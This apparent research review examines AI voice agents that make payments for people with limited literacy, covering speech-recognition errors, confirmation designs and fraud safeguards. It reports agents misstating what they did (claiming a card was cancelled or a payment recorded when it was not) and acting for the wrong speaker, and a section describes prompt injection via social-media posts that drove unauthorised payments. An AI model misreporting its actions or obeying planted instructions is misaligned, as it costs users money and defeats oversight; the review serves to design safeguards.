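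People may also be more careful when their own money is at stake. In Akbulut's finance experiment, the chat with a hidden goal raised the share of participants who switched funds from 35% to 62%, but the share who staked their bonus rose only from 52% to 60%. The two measures aren't quite comparable, because participants could stake the bonus on whichever strategy they had chosen. Still, the gap is a reason to expect smaller effects on real borrowing than on imaginary investments.

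An agent can also steer people towards better choices. In Sabour's experiment, the neutral agent was instructed to help the customer. Its users' average rating of the best product rose from 6.2 to 7.2 out of 10, while the average among the manipulative agent's users fell from 6.4 to 5.8. However, the neutral agent's users switched to a harmful option almost as often as to the best one.

For people with limited literacy, the measured benefits of voice agents are mostly about access. For example, more of Chaitra's participants got lists of welfare schemes from a voice app than from the government's own app. People who are too wary to use a voice app can miss such benefits, including learning of a pension they are entitled to.

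### Does it help to know that the caller is an AI?

Telling people that a message comes from an AI seems to affect their stated trust in it more than its influence on them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites three studies in which such a notice reduced trust. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study of expert persuaders cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Both findings can be true because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Frantzi's participants found the model about equally persuasive whichever side it argued, although it moved opinions much further on one side than the other.

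The participants in Sabour's and Akbulut's financial experiments knew they were dealing with an AI, but it still steered many of them. Neither experiment had a comparison group who thought they were talking to a person, so neither can show whether knowing this was an AI reduced the effect.

The research on labels was about written messages. On a phone call, the label would be a sentence at the start, such as "I am an automated assistant". This would mean little to someone who has never used an automated assistant, like the people who tried to talk to Medhi's recording. Others would take it as a sign that the call is genuine. Some of the Americans who listened to the scam calls in Bhatti's study expected a bank to use an automated voice.

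The sentence also leaves out what the lender has told the agent to sell, which is what a borrower most needs to know. The woman buying the sewing machine would learn far more from "The bank has asked me to offer you the longer loan first, and it costs 2,000 rupees more." Sabour's participants had no such warning, and these experiments did not test whether one would have changed their choices.

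## How can the agent pay the wrong person or be turned against its user?

A voice agent with nothing to sell can still cost its user money. It may mishear the payee's number, report a payment it never made, or act on someone else's words. The user can correct a mistake only if she learns of it, and most records of what the agent did are in writing, which she may struggle to read.

### How often software mishears

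Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a correct one, count the words the software replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I), and divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a woman says "send five hundred rupees to Ramesh" and the software writes "send nine hundred rupees to Suresh", two of the six words are wrong, a word error rate of 33%. This measure treats all words alike, so a lost article and a changed digit can count equally, although, as *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) points out, only the digit may put a wrong value into a computer. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) therefore counts errors on sums of money separately, but the Indian tests described here do not.

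In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 speech recognition systems on 536 hours of unscripted conversation in 15 languages. Many of the 36,691 speakers used cheap phones and poor connections. The best system for Hindi got 5% of words wrong, while the best for Bhojpuri and Maithili, two languages of northern Bihar, got 18% and 25% wrong. Average error rates ranged from about 4% to 44% across districts. They were highest for people who had moved away from home, at 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu. The migrant worker whom the head of Bhashini hopes to serve could easily be in this position.

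Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, came closest to a test by literacy, recruiting 5,099 speakers of 22 Indian languages with varied schooling. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate more than five points higher for speakers with no schooling than for graduates. The other systems showed little or no gap, so a bank can largely avoid this problem by testing systems before buying one.

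In *Voice of India*, the systems did slightly worse with speakers aged 18 to 22 than with those over 46. This is weak evidence about people in their seventies, some of whom speak slowly. In *Vimarsha*, even the best system got 67% of words wrong when people spoke fewer than two characters a second, as someone might while trying to remember a phone number.

Poor sound and short sentences also raise error rates. In *Voice of India*, Gemini 3 Pro got 13% of words wrong in the clearest quarter of the recordings and 23% in the worst quarter. Amazon's system got 10% wrong in stretches of speech longer than five seconds and 19% in those shorter than two. An instruction that short, such as "500 to Ramesh", has few other words to help the system guess an unclear one.

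Error rates vary even more across African languages. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems on unscripted speech. The most accurate, made by the researchers' own company, got 24% of words wrong on average across 14 languages. It got 20% wrong in sentences with numbers and 23% in sentences with names, compared with 16% in general speech. These figures cover every word in the sentence, so the rate for the numbers themselves could be higher or lower. *WaxalNet* (2026) reports rates from 11% for Luganda to about 70% for Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana. In *PazaBench* (2026), the median rate across all the models tested was at least 96% in every African language family, presumably because many of the models had hardly any training in these languages.

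*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports that even in English, most speech recognition systems tested got more than 40% of words wrong when people with African accents said names, numbers or financial commands.

Many people also mix English into their own language. Mixed speech and specialised vocabulary are both harder for software to recognise. The table compares the best error rates from *Voice of India* and *AfriVox-v2* with those from two harder tests, *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) and *AfriSwitch* (2026).

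| Language | Everyday conversation | Harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5% | 16% (farming) |
| Odia | 14% | 35% (farming) |
| Telugu | 18% | 33% (farming) |
| Swahili | 7% | 34% (mixed with English) |
| Hausa | 27% | 32% (mixed with English) |
| Yoruba | 27% | 46% (mixed with English) |

The tests used different systems and scoring rules, so the subject matter explains only part of the gap. An error rate of 27% doesn't mean that 27% of payments go wrong. An agent can ignore a misheard "please", and it can match a garbled name against the user's contacts, but it can't check the phone number of someone new this way.

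### A misheard phone number

Indian mobile numbers have ten digits, and one wrong digit can send the money to a stranger. If the software gets each digit right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). At 98% per digit, that falls to about 82%.

A read-back lets users catch some of these mistakes. If they miss 30% of the wrong orders, about 3% of all orders (0.3 × 9.6%) still go out wrong at 99% accuracy, and about 5.5% do at 98%. The 30% figure is optimistic, since volunteers in the dictation experiments missed about half of the errors.

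Two further checks reduce this. First, the payment system can reject a number that has no account. The table assumes that half of the wrong numbers have one. The share would be lower if wrong numbers were random, since about 555 million people use UPI and there are some four billion possible Indian mobile numbers. But phone companies hand out numbers in blocks, so a real number with one digit changed is more likely to be in use. Second, the agent can read out the name on the account. If a woman who meant to pay Ramesh hears "Sunita Devi", the table assumes that she again misses the mistake 30% of the time.

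| Wrong orders remaining, per 1,000 | 99% right per digit | 98% right per digit |
|---|---|---|
| After the agent hears the number | 96 | 183 |
| After it reads the digits back | 29 | 55 |
| After the system rejects numbers without an account | 14 | 27 |
| After the agent speaks the registered name | 4 | 8 |

The last row is the least certain, because a user distracted enough to miss a wrong digit may well miss a wrong name too. If the same people always missed both, the name would add no protection. Some correct payments would also sound wrong, because a shop's account may be in the owner's name, or a sister's in her husband's. Rejecting a number that has no account doesn't depend on the user's attention. The top row is probably too high because it assumes that mistakes in different digits are independent. A passing lorry can drown out three digits at once, and the same number of mistakes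 affects fewer phone numbers when they are clustered.

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested voice agents that phoned simulated English speakers to ask for details such as names, dates and phone numbers. The simulated speakers cooperated fully and corrected any wrong read-back. The agents took down a phone number exactly right under all three test conditions (ordinary, very noisy and full of interruptions) only 47% of the time. If the conditions were equally hard and independent, that would mean about 78% on a single call, which is below the 82% in the calculation above, even though the agents could check what they had heard. For people's names, the agents were right under all three conditions 30% of the time. An agent that received the same details as text made no mistakes.

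Agents were also bad at repairing errors. When they checked a detail they had misheard, they corrected it only 24% to 37% of the time. Some kept the mistake, and others made up a replacement. Ray and Barres gave the agents a fixed procedure: ask, have the caller spell the answer or read it back, correct it and confirm. This raised the share of details they got right under all three conditions by 14 to 31 percentage points and added 21 to 28 seconds to the call. A caller who can't read can repeat digits but probably can't spell "Ramesh", so she could use only part of the procedure. Checking each detail against the records and letting the agent try again raised success on calls with several details from 64% to 82%, which supports rejecting numbers that have no account.

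### Reporting a payment that never happened

Better hearing alone would not make voice agents reliable. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of retail, airline and telecom tasks, agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic audio. Some failures appear when tasks move to speech, and the survey *Voice Agents* (2026) attributes a substantial share of them to the agents' behaviour, not just their hearing. Text-based agents also mishandle money. In *Bank-World* (2026), four models attempted office work at two simulated banks. Some paid the correct total but divided it wrongly among the recipients, and some paid while approval was still pending.

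For someone who relies on listening, the worst error is a false report. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents on the card desk of a fictional bank, using 3,300 simulated calls. The agents completed between 43% and 71% of the calls. A conservative review of the failures found at least 27 cases, across ten of the agents, in which the agent's words did not match its actions. One agent told the caller that it had cancelled a replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only placed the order. The 27 cases made up about 2% of the failed checks.

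*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) simulated deliberately difficult calls about electricity bills, with two to four requests in each. The caller was a program that could hear the agent but not see what it did, which is close to the position of a customer who can't read. The program considered its goal met on 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54%) had failed, and these made up roughly four in ten of all failed calls. Some of the failures it missed were minor, such as leaving out a figure. In others, the agent gave an assurance such as "your payment is recorded" when it had not recorded the right amount.

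An agent can state a false balance without making it up. In three of the tasks, which no agent solved, a customer was up to date with her bills but behind on an instalment plan. The software that the agents consulted covered only the bills and returned an overdue amount of zero, which the agents repeated without checking the plan. Agents can also make things up, and *EVA-Bench* (2026) scores this separately because an agent can complete a task correctly and still misstate a fee or misread a code aloud.

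A customer who can read may notice that no receipt has arrived for her electricity payment, but one who can't may not find out until the company cuts off her power. If she asks the agent in the meantime, it may repeat the false report that the bill was paid.

All these tests used simulated callers, and none measured payments in an Indian or African language. *IndicFDB* (2026) tested seven voice agents in ten Indian languages, but only on the timing and quality of their replies.

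### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads or hears

A language model receives its user's instructions together with everything else it reads or hears, and can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting an instruction in a message or web page that the agent will process.

*Agentic Literacy Debt* (Nama, 2026) describes attacks in 2025 on users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people control through messaging apps. Attackers put instructions in public social media posts, and agents that processed those posts made cryptocurrency payments without their users' permission. The users never saw the instructions and had not been careless. The paper is conceptual and gives no figures for how often this happened.

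People with limited literacy may be more exposed, because reading messages aloud is one of the most useful things an agent can do for them. An agent that reads a woman all her texts also processes the fraudulent ones. If the agent can also make payments, a fraudulent text could in principle trigger a payment from her account even if she doesn't believe it.

In *VAmoS Bench*, a caller spoke instructions meant to override the bank's rules, and the voice agents broke the safety rule in none of the 32 calls that the researchers could score, though this is a small sample of one simple attack. Meyer and her co-authors cite research in which attackers hid instructions in sound so that listeners would not notice them, but those attackers had full access to the model.

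Nama adds that agents typically act first and report afterwards, and that their detailed logs are written for software developers. Even a good reader would struggle with such a log. A user who can't read would have to ask the agent what it had done, and the attacker may have told it what to answer.

### Fake assistants and helplines

A fraudster can set up a phone line or voice app that sounds like the bank's, without attacking the real agent. Someone who can read can compare the number with the one printed on her bank card, or notice a misspelt name in the app store. Someone who can't read often gets the number from a neighbour or a voice note, and recognises the service by its greeting, which anybody can copy.

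Honest services also get customers used to giving out information. The agent in the electricity test asked each caller for an account number, a full name and one more detail, such as the last four digits of a card. A fake helpline could ask the same questions and also ask for the PIN.

The real agent may even help a fraudster prepare by giving out a customer's details, which make the fraudster sound much more like the bank when he calls her. In *VAmoS Bench*, the bank's agents nearly always refused callers who posed as bank employees. But when callers tried to find out a customer's name or address, the agents handled only 11 of 33 calls correctly.

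A fake assistant can also delay discovery of the fraud by saying that the payment has gone through. The victim may believe this until the real payee asks for the money. Nobody seems to have counted how often people with limited literacy encounter fake assistants, so the evidence for this risk comes from what fraudsters already do with ordinary phone calls.

### Other people on a shared phone

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when several people talk to one agent. Groups of two to seven simulated people had different goals and permissions, and some of them were not allowed to do what they asked. The four agents that could take actions did so for the wrong person, or beyond that person's authority, in 22% to 72% of sessions, depending on the agent. This can happen because the software that carries out an action accepts whichever name the agent gives, and nothing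 checks whose voice made the request. In one session, a diner with no permissions asked about a restaurant booking, and the agent looked it up under another diner's name.

The researchers designed these sessions to cause conflicts, so a family at home would probably see fewer errors. But a single extra voice can cause errors. In the electricity test, agents completed 39% of calls made in silence, 41% with street noise, 27% with café chatter and only 9% with a television on. Some agents answered the television as if it were the customer.

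On UPI, the PIN limits the damage. A nephew who calls out "make it five thousand" may change the order, but his aunt still has to approve the payment with her PIN. The PIN protects her less if he knows it, or if she has let the agent pay small sums without it. If she later asks someone to read her the account history, it may well be the nephew, who could hide the payment.

### What bankers fear, and whom users trust

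When NPCI launched voice payments in 2023, Nitin Chugh of the State Bank of India said that risk rather than technology had kept his bank from offering them widely. According to Preeti Singh's report for Deccan Herald, he did not want people who had just gained access to end up "exposed to vulnerabilities". Akhil Handa of Bank of Baroda saw no "wild demand" and expected people to be most comfortable paying people they knew or merchants in front of them. These payments are also the easiest to check without reading, because the payee can immediately confirm that the money has arrived.

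The Next Web reports that NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, wants systems that can trace what a user told an agent to do and what she agreed to. Such a record would help settle a dispute, but only after the user noticed something was wrong.

Users share some of this caution. For *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) surveyed 268 regular users of voice assistants in the United States. Each read descriptions of 12 failures, such as an assistant mishearing a city's name, and imagined that their own assistant had made the mistake. After each one, they rated how much they would trust it with three tasks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The averages were 3.29 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a colleague and 1.56 for transferring money. The survey had no ratings from before the failures, so it doesn't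 measure how much the failures reduced trust. The participants could read, and none had lost money.

The researchers also interviewed 12 users. Many had stopped using the assistant for a task that went wrong, relied on it for easier ones such as playing music, and later tried the original task again. This is a sensible way to decide how far to trust a machine when its mistakes are obvious, such as playing the wrong song. But if an agent has sent two payments to strangers and the user can't read the receipts, it will seem to her as reliable as one that has never made a mistake.

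## Which confirmations and warnings work without reading?

Users who can't read receipts need another way to learn that a payment is wrong, preferably before they make it. Payment apps already include warnings, and India's central bank has proposed further checks. Researchers have tested hardly any of these measures with people who can't read, so the arguments for and against each one are based mostly on how it works and who could get around it.

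### Warnings in a simulated payment app

The best evidence on Indian payment warnings comes from *To Pay or Not to Pay?*, in which 46 UPI users judged honest and fraudulent payments. The researchers built an imitation app with the four kinds of warning they found in PhonePe, Google Pay and Paytm. A coloured badge marked the payee as reported for fraud (red), unverified (yellow) or verified (green). A line of text told users that the amount would be deducted. A notification asked them to recheck the details, and the fourth warning did the same but froze the screen.

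Participants operated the app over a Zoom call. Each decided on five payments, drawn at random from five honest and five fraudulent scenarios, and the app varied the warnings at random. Participants made the right choice, paying an honest request or refusing a fraudulent one, 82.58% of the time with warnings and 65.38% without. These percentages are consistent with 147 right choices out of 178 and 34 out of 52, for a total of 230 decisions, the number 46 people would have made. Because only about 52 decisions were made without warnings, the true gap could plausibly be from 3 to 31 percentage points.

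Participants also rated how well they thought each warning worked. Badges averaged 8.26 out of 10, the notice that froze the screen 7.67, the ordinary notification 7.14, and the line about the deduction 7.08. An app with no warnings got 4.78. These ratings are opinions, and the study didn't measure which warning prevented the most mistakes.

These results are weak evidence about people with limited literacy. Of the 46 participants, 38 were college graduates and 35 worked or studied in IT, and all had used UPI. The researchers recruited them in 2022, largely through university mailing lists, and had them fill in a survey first. The researchers call the results most relevant to young, educated Indians, and expect people in a hurry on a real phone to do worse. Three of the four warnings were text, so someone who can't read would have lost most of the benefit.

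The badge might work without its words. When MicroSave tested wallet designs in India, participants who read little or not at all took green to mean "go ahead" and red to mean "cancel", because those are the colours for answering and rejecting a call. A large red badge could therefore stop a user who can't read the label. Yellow has no such meaning. Green is a risk because a user might take it as an instruction to carry on, and 45 of the 46 participants in the UPI study said trust in the payee mattered to their decisions. A fraudster who got one account verified would benefit from that trust. The researchers also point out that if apps awarded badges based on user reports, attackers could get honest accounts marked as untrustworthy.

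### Digits, banknotes, names and faces

Showing the amount in large digits while the agent speaks lets people who can read digits compare what they see with what they hear. This works for small sums but fails for many people at four digits. MicroSave gave 5,025 rupees in cash to 88 adults who struggled with written numbers, and later asked them to find the same amount in a list of five. Only 34 could, although nearly three-quarters had counted the cash correctly. Another 26 gave no answer, and 28 chose wrongly, mostly picking amounts like 525 or 5,250.

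So the screen should show banknotes as well. A payment of 500 rupees would appear as one 500-rupee note and 5,000 as ten, which nobody is likely to confuse. The method suits round sums best, because counting the 40 notes and coins in MicroSave's test took more than three minutes on average. The agent could also speak the digits one at a time ("five, zero, zero") so that the user can match each one to the screen. Nobody seems to have tried this, but CGAP's *Cash* reports that most people with little or no schooling recognise single digits, which suggests they could do it.

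People can also learn digits by using them. CGAP describes Anusha, a 29-year-old farmer who never went to school. Her employer in Bangalore taught her to read the clock on her phone so that she would arrive on time. She later became an early user of a bank account and an ATM.

Digits also keep the amount private, because other people in the shop can't hear them. If the user reads digits, the phone can speak the payee's name and show the amount only on the screen. If not, it should at least play the amount through the earpiece, as in a normal call.

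The payee's registered name is a natural detail to confirm alongside the amount. Indian banks already have a facility for looking it up, according to *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper from the country's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). Hearing the name lets users catch a misheard phone number or a payee switched by a faulty agent. It protects less against a persuasive caller, who can tell the victim beforehand, "Our cashier is Sunita Devi, so you will hear her name." The name also misleads honest users when a shop's account is in the owner's wife's name.

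Participants in the UPI study asked for photos of payees. Photos uploaded by the payees themselves would do more harm than good, because a thief could upload a bank's logo or a picture of the victim's son. A photo that the user saves herself, for an account she has already paid successfully, is much better, because a stranger's account then appears without one. The phone book of pictures in MicroSave's wallet design could be a starting point. The bank would have to tie each photo to an account number, because an agent that matched photos by name could show a payee's face above somebody else's account. A relative who holds the phone could still swap the pictures.

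### Repeating the amount

Most confirmations ask for a "yes", which is easy to give without listening. An agent could instead ask, "How much are you sending, and to whom?" This may help most against fake refunds. A woman who believes she is about to collect 2,000 rupees would have to answer a question about sending it, and the scammer on the phone with her would have to explain why. He may well convince her, since she trusts him.

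The evidence that repeating details helps is indirect. In Ray and Barres's tests, a procedure that included reading details back made voice agents more accurate, but the callers were simulated. Software that mistakes "five hundred" for "nine hundred" may mishear it a second time, and a hijacked agent can ignore the caller's answer.

Typing the amount on the bank's own keypad avoids both problems, but the user again has to understand place value to know how many zeros to press. Whether people find keys or speech easier seems to depend on how good the speech software is. *FormBharo* (2026), a paper on a voice agent that helps low-income mothers in rural Maharashtra enrol in a pregnancy-care programme, cites evidence that users of early phone services preferred keys to poor speech recognition. It also cites a 2009 experiment in which a carefully designed speech menu worked better than the keypad,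 both for people with limited literacy and for readers.

### The bank's call-back and the PIN

A call-back works on any phone. The bank rings the user, reads out the payee and amount from its own record, and asks her to approve the payment, much as happens on Bhashini's payment line.

Anyone can phone and claim to be the bank. India's telecom regulator has directed firms to make calls about transactions from numbers starting with 1600 and marketing calls from numbers starting with 1400. People who can read digits could learn to look for these prefixes. But a prefix is only a clue, since two people in Pakistan told the newspaper Dawn that fraudulent calls had shown their bank's official number.

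A call-back from the bank is safer if it asks the user only to press 1 to pay or 2 to stop, because a key pressed on a thief's fake call approves no payment. If the bank asks for the PIN, as it does on Bhashini's line, a thief can collect it with a fake call. It is safer still for the user to ring the bank herself on a number she knows, though this takes another minute and perhaps a second attempt when the signal is poor.

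Smartphone users should type their PIN on the bank's screen and never speak it. The agent and everyone in the shop can hear a spoken PIN, and saying it aloud gets customers used to doing what fraudulent callers ask. People can remember the rule "Never say your PIN to anybody, including the machine" without writing it down. Typing the PIN is not much of a burden either, since MicroSave found that people who couldn't use letters remembered numeric PINs fairly easily, though they remembered pictures for longer.

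Users can also approve payments with a fingerprint. *Toward Accessible Mobile Money* describes a design that uses biometric approval for people with visual impairments. Unlike a PIN, a fingerprint can't be read out to a caller. But neither one checks who is being paid, and a helper standing beside the user can ask for her finger as easily as for her PIN.

### An hour to think

Fraudsters rely on rushing their victims. In April 2026 the RBI's discussion paper proposed holding transfers of 10,000 rupees or more to individuals and small businesses for an hour, during which the payer could cancel. Singapore's banks already impose at least 12 hours of restrictions after certain risky steps, including a first transfer to a new payee. British banks can hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

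A delay works without reading if the bank announces it aloud and lets the user cancel by pressing a key. But the RBI's 10,000-rupee threshold would have missed many poorer victims. Transfers above that amount made up 98.5% of the money in reported fraud cases but only about 45% of the cases, and the average UPI fraud is about 7,500 rupees. Holding the first payment to any new payee, as Singapore does, would catch these smaller frauds too.

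An hour helps only if the victim uses it to check. The man in Kolkata who paid someone posing as Ajoy could have used it to ring the real Ajoy. The security guard in Bhopal had plenty of time, since he paid his supposed friend over more than one day, but nothing prompted him to check. The announcement should therefore include an instruction, such as "Ring Ramesh now, on the number you always use."

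Fraudsters will adapt to a compulsory one-hour delay on payments. The RBI would have let customers exempt urgent payments and trusted payees, but it acknowledged in its paper that callers may talk victims into using the exemption. A caller can also split the sum into smaller payments or tell the victim that the delay is routine. The delay would also hurt honest users when a relative really is in hospital. By November the RBI had dropped the compulsory delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026).

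### A second person's approval

The RBI kept its other idea, a trusted person who approves large transfers. IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026) describes the draft rules of 23 November. The customer nominates a trusted person and sets the amount above which that person must approve a transfer. For each transfer over the limit, the bank sends the trusted person the amount and the payee's name, account number and mobile number. If the trusted person refuses, or doesn't answer within an hour, the transfer fails. The scheme is voluntary, and the trusted person has no access to the account or liability for it. Banks would have to offer it from July 2027.

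For someone who can't read, approval by a trusted second person may be the strongest check. That person may be able to read, sees the order as the bank received it, and isn't on the phone with the fraudster, so they could catch an agent's error as well as a scam. However, the draft excludes UPI, the network that most Indian voice payments use. (UPI Circle, a separate feature, lets an account holder approve payments that a relative starts from the account.) No trial has yet measured how often trusted people spot fraud, or how often they approve whatever arrives because they are busy. A fraudster with a cloned voice could also call the trusted person.

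The serious objection to requiring a trusted person's approval is that this person can gain control over the user's money. Business Today's *Can a trusted family member stop you from losing your life savings* (2026) raises questions about financial independence and privacy. These questions are most serious for women who use a husband's or son's phone. If he is the trusted person, he learns whom she pays and how much, and he can stop a payment by not approving it. The rule that both must consent gives her little protection if he operates the phone and can set the limit at 100 rupees himself. This is a realistic concern, since many of the Pakistani women in the GSMA's survey reported family disapproval.

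Other countries give the second person less power. The table compares the two Indian proposals with foreign arrangements that the Reserve Bank of India describes.

| Arrangement | When the second person gets involved | Can that person stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| RBI proposal, April 2026 | Transfers above 50,000 rupees; compulsory from age 70 and for people with disabilities, unless they opt out | Yes |
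| RBI draft, November 2026 | Transfers above a limit the customer chooses; voluntary for everyone | Yes, by refusing or by not answering |
| Ireland | The bank can't reach the customer, or suspects fraud or abuse | No |
| Some American banks | The bank suspects fraud | No, unless the customer has granted a power of attorney |

The Irish version works better than the Indian one for a woman whose relatives hold the phone, because her contact doesn't learn about ordinary payments. She would also be safer if her contact were someone outside the household, such as a sister, and if she could change the contact at a branch without the old one finding out. But the Irish version is a weaker check, because the contact can't stop a payment and can only try to talk her out of it.

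### Code words

A family can agree on a word that any relative must give before asking for money by phone. The word requires no reading or technology. Like the home name that one Kenyan asked for, it can expose a cloned voice because an impostor may not know it.

I know of no trial that measured how well it works, but the likely failures are easy to list.

The mother may forget to ask for the family word because the caller's voice has already convinced her. The caller may also have an excuse for not giving it, such as a head injury or a dying battery. Anyone who overhears the word or records the call can use it next time, so the family has to change it after each use. A question with a fresh answer, such as who came to dinner on Sunday, avoids that problem. The family should never tell the voice agent the word, but the agent could help by asking, "Did he give you the family word?" before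 a payment to a new account.

A code word does not protect against a caller who poses as the bank. If a caller claims to be a relative, the person can hang up and dial that relative's usual number instead of asking for a code word.

### Payment boxes that speak

Many Indian shops have a soundbox, a small speaker that announces UPI payments as they arrive. It helps protect shopkeepers who can't read against forged payment messages, which customers used to trick the street vendors in Jain's study. The announcement comes from the payment company, so a customer can't fake it by editing a text. He could still play a recorded announcement on his own phone, and a vendor in a noisy market would have to notice that the sound came from the wrong place.

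The box also helps the person paying. If she tells her agent to send 80 rupees to the vegetable seller and the seller's box announces 80 rupees, she knows the money reached the right place. If the box stays silent, she can query the payment while she is still at the stall. Neither of them has to read anything to use this independent check, but it comes after the money has moved, and bystanders can hear what the seller earns.

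That independence could disappear. Business Today's *Can the soundbox become a bank branch?* (2026) reports that several companies want the box to do more than confirm payments, and that one of them, ToneTag of Bengaluru, thinks it could become a bank branch. If the same box took spoken orders and announced the results, a single fault could corrupt both the order and the announcement.

### Warnings during a call or payment

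PhonePe, one of India's largest payment apps, introduced PhonePe Protect in November 2025. According to the OECD's *PhonePe Uses AI to Prevent Digital Payment Fraud in India*, the feature checks the payee against the telecom department's Financial Fraud Risk Indicator, which flags suspicious mobile numbers, and then warns the user or blocks the payment. A block works even if the user can't read, but a warning works for that user only if the app speaks it. Fraudsters can evade both by using a number that nobody has flagged yet.

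Other systems listen to the call itself. *Robot Operator* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small household robot in Taiwan that answers internet calls before the user does. A language model keeps the caller talking while software transcribes the caller's words and looks for terms common in scams. If at least half of the sentences in a three-minute stretch resemble fraud, the robot says "Fraud warning" three times. A spoken alarm before the user talks to the caller is a good idea for someone who can't read, but the robot announces safe calls in writing.

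The detector is much less convincing than the alarm. Liu's team built it from 1,217 sentences in online posts about fraud, which software sorted into four groups. They labelled one group of 240 sentences "safe", but it consisted of advice on avoiding scams, such as not clicking links in emails, so the software had no examples of ordinary conversation. Its list of suspicious words includes "money", "bank", "card", "problem" and "wife", so a son who rings about a lost bank card could easily set it off. The paper describes no trial with users and gives no false-alarm rate. Any such system also has to listen to private calls.

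False alarms matter because fraud is rare. India reports about seven UPI frauds per million payments. The table shows the result for a million payments with a very good detector, one that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags one honest payment in a thousand. It assumes that one payment in twenty goes to a new payee and that these include all the frauds.

| | Warn on any payment | Warn only on first payments to a payee |
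|---|---|---|
| Payments checked | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Frauds caught | 6 | 6 |
| False warnings | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 0.6% | 11% |

On a network that handles 750 million payments a day, a detector that checked every payment would produce about 750,000 false warnings daily, and users would learn to dismiss them. If it checked only payments to new payees, each warning would be far more likely to be correct. The share of correct warnings would be below 11%, though, because honest new payees probably look more suspicious than old ones.

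The UPI study couldn't detect this fatigue. Half of its scenarios were fraudulent, so warnings were right far more often than they would be in real life, and five payments are too few for anyone to tire of them. False warnings are also harder to handle for users who can't read. They can't check the payee's details and decide that the app is wrong, so they must either obey the warning and leave an honest shopkeeper unpaid or find someone to help.

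Warnings given only in writing may leave a customer who can't read them worse off. Informist's *RBI issues draft norms on customer liability in digital transactions* reports that, under the RBI's March 2026 draft, ignoring a specific scam warning from the bank could count as negligence by the customer. The bank could then treat her as negligent for ignoring a warning she never knew existed.

The RBI's November draft includes a Stop Switch, which would let a user who realises mid-call that something is wrong block new outgoing payments with one tap. According to MK's *RBI draft*, existing recurring payments would continue, and turning payments back on would need authentication at least as strong as turning them off. People can use a big red button without reading, but those with basic phones would need the same function on a short number they can dial.

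### Sending 500 rupees by voice, for a user who reads digits

The woman who wants to send 500 rupees to Ramesh can combine several of these checks with little extra work. In the sequence below, her bank controls a screen that the agent cannot draw, read or tap. Nobody has tested the whole sequence with users.

| Step | What happens | Independent check? |
|---|---|---|
| Order | She tells the agent, "500 rupees to Ramesh." | No |
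| Read-back | The agent answers, "You are sending money to Ramesh. How much?" She repeats the amount. | No, because the agent controls both the question and the order |
| Bank's screen | The bank shows 500 in large digits, a picture of one 500-rupee note, and the photo she saved for Ramesh's account. The earpiece plays the registered name. | **Yes** |
| PIN | She keys in her PIN on the bank's screen. | No, because it proves who is paying and not who gets the money |
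| Hold, for a new payee only | The bank announces a one-hour wait and tells her to ring Ramesh on his usual number. One key cancels the payment. | **Yes**, because Ramesh answers for himself |
| Receipt | The bank reads out the payee and amount, and Ramesh confirms that the money has come. | **Yes**, but too late to stop the payment |

If the agent repeats "500 rupees" but then orders a payment of 5,000 to Suresh Traders, the bank's screen shows four digits, ten banknotes and no photo, and she hears a stranger's name. If the agent changes only the payee, the digits look right, but the missing photo and the stranger's name still reveal the error, which she could not have caught from the digits alone.

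The screen helps much less if a caller with Ramesh's cloned voice has told her to expect a new account in another name. Everything she sees and hears then matches the caller's story, so she depends on the hold and on her call to the real Ramesh. A basic phone can't show her the digits and pictures, so she has to call the bank and listen to its record of the payment instead. Payments to Ramesh's usual account aren't held, so the only extra work is repeating one amount, looking at one screen and listening for one name.

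## How much should an agent be allowed to pay without asking?

The checks on the 500-rupee payment to Ramesh all assume that the user approves every payment. Payment companies want to remove that step for small, routine purchases, so that an AI agent can order rice and pay the electricity bill under a mandate, a permission that the customer gives once.

### What a mandate fixes in advance

Suppose a woman lets her agent spend up to 1,000 rupees at one grocery shop in December. She grants this mandate from her own account, normally by entering her PIN. Her bank records the amount, the shop and the end date, and checks each later payment against them, so a payment of 1,200 rupees, or one to another shop, should fail. The mandate ends on 31 December unless she cancels it sooner.

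Spending limits protect her better if the bank enforces them. If she only tells the agent to stay under 1,000 rupees, a misheard number or an instruction planted by an attacker can make it pay more. A limit held by the bank caps the loss at 1,000 rupees whatever goes wrong in the agent.

A bank can enforce only the terms recorded in the payment mandate. Seth (2026), in *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, imagines telling an agent to keep the weekly grocery bill under 2,000 rupees, and asks what happens if it orders a cheaper product than the usual one. The bank would see 1,900 rupees going to a grocer and approve the payment, whether the money bought rice or biscuits.

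### UPI Circle and Reserve Pay

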